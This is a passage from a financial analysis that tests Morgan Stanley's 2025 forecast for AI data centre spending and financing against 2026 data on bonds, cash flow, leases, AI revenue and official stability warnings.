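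The first four rows are the closest match to the bank's $200bn. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228bn to $296bn for bonds issued by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026. Adding either figure for 2025 gives a two-year total of about $340bn to $420bn.

Morgan Stanley's $200bn forecast was for additional bonds, so it's fairer to subtract what hyperscalers would normally have issued. Bank of America puts their average at about $28bn a year in 2020–24. Subtracting two years of that leaves $280bn to $360bn, still well above the forecast with two years left to run.

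Morgan Stanley correctly judged that the companies could borrow this much, but wrongly expected that they would not. It said bond sales might exceed $200bn if AI revenue grew faster than expected, but it thought companies would rely on cash and leases first and borrow more heavily towards 2028. Instead, borrowing surged in the first eighteen months. Amazon is now the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to 金融界.

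Morgan Stanley's newer forecast for all AI-related debt may be too low as well. In June 2026 the bank expected nearly $570bn for the full year, more than double the 2025 figure. The Fed's count had passed $680bn by October, although the Fed defines AI-related debt differently.

So far the bank has been right that there would be enough lenders, but they have become choosier. In August, investors withdrew a much larger share of their initial orders for new bonds, 金融界 reports. By late October some American developers were paying as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and 10% on riskier ones, whereas data centre ABS had cost about 5.5% on average from 2022 to mid-2025. Part of the increase reflects higher interest rates generally, as some US government bond yields had reached their highest level since 2002. The bank had worried that rates would collapse and lenders would run short of money,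 but rates rose and investors had to absorb a very large supply of bonds.

### Private credit and securitised debt

The $800bn forecast for private credit is much harder to check. The Fed's count includes private securities that companies sell to large institutions under US Rule 144A, but it leaves out another class of private placement, according to EconoTimes. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing is outstanding, and says private credit deals make the total harder to measure.

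Subtracting the five companies' bonds from the Fed's $680bn leaves roughly $380bn to $450bn. That remainder includes ordinary bonds from developers and other technology companies, and still excludes some private loans.

Companies' borrowing has moved towards the mix that Morgan Stanley expected. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) describes the Fed's finding that companies now combine corporate bonds with private debt, structured credit (which includes securitised debt) and project finance, which is lending to a single project. This supports the bank's general argument, but not any particular dollar figure.

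The forecast for securitised debt looked cautious when it was published. Developers had sold about $12.2bn of data centre ABS and CMBS in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The bank's full-year forecast of $17bn implied less than $5bn in the second half, an odd assumption for a market it expected to grow quickly.

### Less spare cash, more commitments

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of $62bn in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209bn a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's calculation. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1bn, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for sales of its own AI chips.

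The 2025 forecast implied that operating cash of almost $3 trillion and capex of $1.6 trillion would leave the hyperscalers with about $310bn of free cash flow a year on average. They would have paid some $140bn of that to shareholders, more than twice what the four companies have now.

Even so, the $1.4 trillion from cash flow looks about right so far. Hyperscaler capex for 2025 and 2026 should come to about $1.15 trillion. Subtracting bond sales, as the bank did, leaves $730bn to $810bn, or slightly more than half of the $1.4 trillion at the halfway point. This is only approximate, because the lists of companies don't match exactly and some bonds refinance old debt. But it suggests that the hyperscalers have turned to bonds because their capex is much higher than forecast, rather than because their cash flow fell short.

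By March 2026, hyperscalers had also signed more than $600bn of leases that had not yet begun. By August, Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of these leases at five companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. The bank also found $1.7 trillion of commitments to buy chips, memory and networking equipment at those five plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The seven had about $770bn of debt and leases on their balance sheets.

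Alphabet's purchase commitments have grown fastest of those reported. They rose from $72.5bn in 2025 to $707bn by the time of the bank's August analysis, and to $924bn at the end of September. The bank's 2025 report discussed leases at length, but its breakdown of how the gap would be filled did not include purchase commitments on anything near this scale.

These promises can't simply be added to the companies' debts or to the $1.5 trillion gap. They cover payments over many years, with no discount for those due far in the future, and Axios notes that companies could renegotiate some of them. The promises don't provide money themselves, but developers and suppliers borrow against them, so a hyperscaler's promise to pay rent can support a loan on another company's balance sheet.

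The $1.1 trillion of leases could support roughly $730bn to $1 trillion of data centres, excluding the chips that tenants usually bring themselves. This assumes 15-year leases with annual rent of 7–10% of the upfront cost, so that payments total 1.05 to 1.5 times that cost. Shorter leases would imply more construction. Morgan Stanley forecast $1.3 trillion of data centre construction worldwide over four years, so its prediction that hyperscalers would lease heavily has held up well. But it was wrong that leasing would let them avoid the bond market for a while.

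## Whether the spending is a bubble

People who call AI spending a bubble can mean different things. Some doubt that companies will spend the money, though spending is already ahead of Morgan Stanley's forecast. Others think companies will spend the money and never earn it back, which depends on how much customers pay for AI. Still others think investors have paid too much for the shares and loans, which can happen even in a profitable industry.

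The $2.9 trillion is a forecast of spending, so it could be right even if investors lost most of the money. But Patkar and colleagues also called the spending "justified by the fundamentals". Morgan Stanley's equity analysts expected revenue from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to rise from $45bn in 2024 to about $1.1 trillion in 2028. They expected margins of nearly 70%.

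### How much revenue would cover the cost

We can test this with some simplified arithmetic of our own. In the 2025 forecast, AI data centres cost $2,465bn over four years, made up of $1,419bn of hardware and $1,046bn of construction. Suppose the hardware lasts six years and the buildings last 20, and the owners want a 7% annual return on the whole sum. The cost per year is:

*$1,419bn ÷ 6 + $1,046bn ÷ 20 + 7% of $2,465bn ≈ $460bn*

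At a 70% margin, every $100 of sales leaves $70 to cover that cost. AI sales would therefore need to reach about $660bn a year, or 60% of the bank's forecast for 2028. Sales could fall 40% short of the forecast and the owners would still get their 7%.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last:

| Life of chips and servers | Yearly cost ($bn) | Revenue needed ($bn) | Share of the $1.1 trillion forecast |
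|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 400 | 575 | 52% |
| 6 years | 460 | 660 | 60% |
| 4 years | 580 | 830 | 75% |
| 3 years | 700 | 1,000 | 91% |

The 70% is a "variable" margin, which normally means the share of revenue left after costs that rise with use, such as electricity. It would leave out researchers' salaries and the cost of training new models. If those costs reduced the margin to 42%, AI would need the full $1.1 trillion in revenue even with six-year chips. But the test is a bit harsh because it includes a return on the full purchase price every year. Spreading the cost in equal payments, as on a mortgage, lowers the revenue needed from $660bn to about $570bn.

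A more serious problem is that companies are spending more than the bank expected. Its October 2026 forecast implies about $4.9 trillion for 2025–28. If the mix of spending stays the same, the revenue needed rises from $660bn to about $1.1 trillion, which is all of the revenue in the 2025 forecast. That revenue figure is probably too high, because the $4.9 trillion includes some spending unrelated to data centres. Still, unless AI revenue also beats the 2025 forecast, most of the original margin between forecast revenue and the revenue needed has gone.

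### What AI earns now

Patkar and colleagues' forecast of $1.1 trillion in AI revenue in 2028 would require revenue to almost triple every year from 2025. Morgan Stanley expected about $50bn in 2025, according to a client note quoted by Elder (2025) in *What'll happen if we spend nearly $3tn on data centres*, an article for the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville. At that growth rate, revenue would reach about $140bn in 2026 and $390bn in 2027.

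Cloud companies don't report AI revenue on a consistent basis, but their total sales are growing very fast. 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026, from which we calculated the last column:

| Business | Revenue ($bn) | Growth on a year earlier | Added revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 12.9 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 10.8 |
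| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 15.6 |
| **Total** | **109.9** | **56%** | **39** |

The added revenue is about $157bn a year. If most of it is from AI, AI revenue could well reach $140bn in 2026. This assumption is generous because conventional cloud services are growing too, and part of Google's increase came from selling its own AI chips to other companies.

The later years look much harder. On this path, AI revenue would have to grow by about $710bn in 2028, 4.5 times what the three cloud businesses together added over the past year. Reaching the $660bn in the break-even test would be easier, but AI revenue would still have to more than double in both 2027 and 2028.

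Adding the sales of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to these figures would count some money twice. Suppose a developer sells $10bn of subscriptions and spends $6bn of that on cloud computing. The developer and its cloud provider report $16bn of revenue between them, but subscribers have paid only $10bn. Cloud revenue can also overstate what customers pay, because a developer can cover its cloud bills with investors' money.

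Some of the benefit does not appear as AI revenue. Meta mainly uses AI to improve its advertising. Its total revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, but its operating profit, excluding a large legal charge, rose only about 11%.

The cloud businesses are also profitable. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8bn, or 39% of its revenue, and Google Cloud made 36%. The equivalent margin in the break-even test, after writing off chips and buildings, is only 26%. But the companies' profits include earnings from older cloud services, and much of the cost of the current building boom has not yet been deducted from them, because companies don't start writing off a data centre until it opens.

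Microsoft has $677bn in signed orders for future commercial sales, up 73% in a year, and expects Azure to grow by 49–50% in the next quarter. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. This is good evidence that there is demand for the data centres, but weaker evidence about 2028, because Microsoft will receive the money only if its customers can pay.

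### The telecoms crash

Patkar and colleagues compared the spending to the late 1990s boom, when telecoms and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks. They described that boom as the last capex cycle of this size and noted that it ended in a severe wave of defaults from 2000 to 2004. But they thought it was "too early" to worry about a repeat.

Spending on communications equipment peaked at an annual rate of $135bn in 2000, and Elder wrote of the aftermath: "The internet hasn’t disappeared, but most of the money did." Before adjusting for inflation, Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast for data centre spending in 2028 was about seven times that peak, and its October 2026 forecast is 13 times the peak. Elder worried that computing power might become a cheap commodity, as bandwidth did. When that happens, a technology can succeed while the people who paid for its infrastructure lose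 their money.

Morgan Stanley told clients that the spending was different from that of the 1990s. It said the hyperscalers had excellent credit and plenty of cash, AI was already earning a positive return, and many kinds of investors would share the risk, whereas in the 1990s companies had carried it on their balance sheets.

The argument based on hyperscalers' financial strength has weakened, because their free cash flow has fallen sharply and they have borrowed far more than Morgan Stanley expected. They are still much stronger financially than most telecoms companies were in 2000. But Elder pointed out that if the strongest companies fund their own spending, a lot of the outside money will go to weaker ones.

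Spreading the risk may protect individual lenders, but it doesn't reduce the total loss if data centres stand empty. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, treats the broader financing of AI as a danger because it creates more links through which trouble can spread. Elder accepted, though, that a wider spread of investors might slow a collapse.

### Chips that wear out

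Fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic many years later, but AI chips age much faster. Patkar and colleagues suggest that a chip lasts four to eight years and a data centre more than 20. Elder says the chips lose 30% of their value every year, which would leave them with 34% of their original value after three years and 12% after six.

A chip that has lost most of its resale value can still earn more than it costs to run, particularly while computing power is scarce, so a steep fall in resale value after three years doesn't mean that chips last only that long. But resale value matters a lot to a lender who has to seize the chips and sell them. A company that writes off a chip evenly over six years would still value it at 50% of its original price after three years, well above the 34% it might fetch.

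Patkar and colleagues expect chip-backed bonds to be repaid gradually over a chip's life. Bonds backed by data centre buildings usually need refinancing, and the analysts report that some investors fear weak demand when that refinancing comes due in about five years.

The shortage of electricity could lengthen or shorten chip lifetimes. If new chips can't get power, companies will keep the old ones running for longer. But if a company has a fixed amount of power and a new chip does much more computing with it, replacing a working chip early can make sense. The $2.9 trillion excludes the cost of replacements, so short lifetimes would raise both total spending and the revenue needed to cover it.

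### More efficient AI

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable language model, and some investors concluded that the world would need fewer data centres. Patkar and colleagues called such concerns "overblown". They argued that cheaper training would bring forward the widespread use of AI, which also takes computing power, and that if one company gave up capacity, others would take it.

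So far they have been right about demand. Bedrock, which lets companies use AI models through Amazon's cloud, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as a year earlier, 央广网 reports. Spending by Fortune 500 customers on the service rose nearly sevenfold. If both figures covered the same customers, the average price of a token would have fallen by almost 60%.

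High usage doesn't guarantee high revenue. If the price of AI falls by 90%, usage has to grow tenfold to keep revenue level. Efficiency gains are therefore a bigger threat to the $1.1 trillion revenue forecast than to the spending forecast, especially if free or cheap models force developers to cut their prices.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for AI computing comes from companies whose suppliers have invested in them. Suppose a chip maker invests $10bn in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker then reports $10bn of sales that were funded by its own investment. If the developer later fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment.

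*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these relationships are. The researchers, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, matched records of investment deals from 2021 to 2025 with data on who supplies whom. By value, 55% of investment in AI companies came from other AI companies. In 46% of that AI-to-AI investment, the two companies also had a supply relationship.

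Multiplying these shares suggests that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies came from their own suppliers or customers. Only 16% of AI-to-AI deals were of this kind, so these deals were on average roughly 4.5 times as large as the others.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked at fewer deals but included debt. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 transactions since 2023, with about $300bn of equity investment and $650bn of debt, against $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Even if the companies spent all of that money on meeting their promises, they would still need another $450bn. In practice they would need more, because they have other bills and must repay the debt.

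Companies have sensible reasons to make these deals. Frost and colleagues note that companies want to secure scarce inputs, and that an AI company's business partners often know more about it than outside investors do, so a supplier's investment can be a well-informed bet. But the break-even test ultimately counts only what outside customers pay, and circular deals make that amount harder to see.

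### What official institutions have found

Official warnings became stronger during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), another BIS staff paper, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". It also found that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing, so shareholders seemed more optimistic than lenders. By June the BIS itself ranked an AI bust among the most alarming threats to global prosperity, according to The Business Times' *AI bust risks ripple effects from growth to credit, BIS says* (2026).

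The BIS returned to the subject on 27 October with *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), which reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI investment.

In its October report, the IMF named a fall in AI-related asset prices as one of three main risks that could set off market turmoil, chosen for their likelihood and potential damage. But the IMF also found that profits at the core AI companies had so far eased the pressure on share valuations, as reported in 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, partly by restricting how much banks can lend to them.

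The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described American share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. A year later, in the most recent assessment, the Bank described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade company bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

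The Bank also put hyperscalers' debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. That sum includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) points out that the figure is not an estimate of losses. The companies will receive chips and buildings in return for much of this money, but they may have to keep paying even if AI revenue is lower than expected.

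The institutions measured how much damage could result if AI spending fails to pay off, not how likely that is.

### Share prices in October and November 2026

On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Chittum puts the loss at $500bn, about two and a half times what Alphabet plans to spend on capex in 2026.

This reflected more than investors' view of data centres. Google Cloud's revenue had just doubled, but Alphabet's total revenue and profit missed expectations. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and investors feared that AI was hurting the business that pays for much of the spending. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after it too missed expectations. Microsoft's rose about 4% on strong results, so investors were still willing to reward a company with high AI spending.

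A broader fall followed in November. Morningstar reports that the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices had partly recovered by the 26th. That paper loss was larger than the $2.9 trillion Morgan Stanley expected the world to spend on data centres through 2028.

The Bank of England linked the volatility to doubts about how fast companies can build data centres and how much they will earn from AI. Hedge funds made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited. That is mildly encouraging, although a fall that partly reverses within days is only a weak test. Such large swings show how unsure investors are about future AI profits, but not whether today's prices are too high.

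### Morgan Stanley's own interest

Morgan Stanley makes money from the borrowing its analysts forecast, and the July 2025 report carries a warning on its cover that the bank's business with companies could affect the objectivity of its research. In a footnote, the bank says it removed its rating and estimates for one company because law or its own policy might bar it from publishing them. Banks often do this when they are working on a deal for the company, but the footnote gives no specific reason.

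According to the disclosures, Morgan Stanley gave its lowest share rating to 10% of the companies that had recently paid it for investment banking, compared with 18% of the others. This could be bias, or it could be that healthy companies do more deals. The figures cover only shares, across all industries, so they are of little use in judging the data centre forecast.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts for both hyperscaler spending and bond sales have so far been too low. That counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that the bank exaggerates how much companies will spend and borrow because it profits from their borrowing.

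Morgan Stanley's underestimate of bond sales doesn't prove that its analysts were free of bias, because a bank that sells bonds also has an interest in reassuring investors. Investors worry when they expect many new bonds, since extra supply can lower the price of the ones they already own. Patkar and colleagues told them that the amount would be "manageable" and that technology companies could keep borrowing cheaply.

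Nobody can yet check the claim that AI will earn about $1.1 trillion in 2028. The bank's financial interest also matters most for this claim, because believing it would make lenders more willing to lend.
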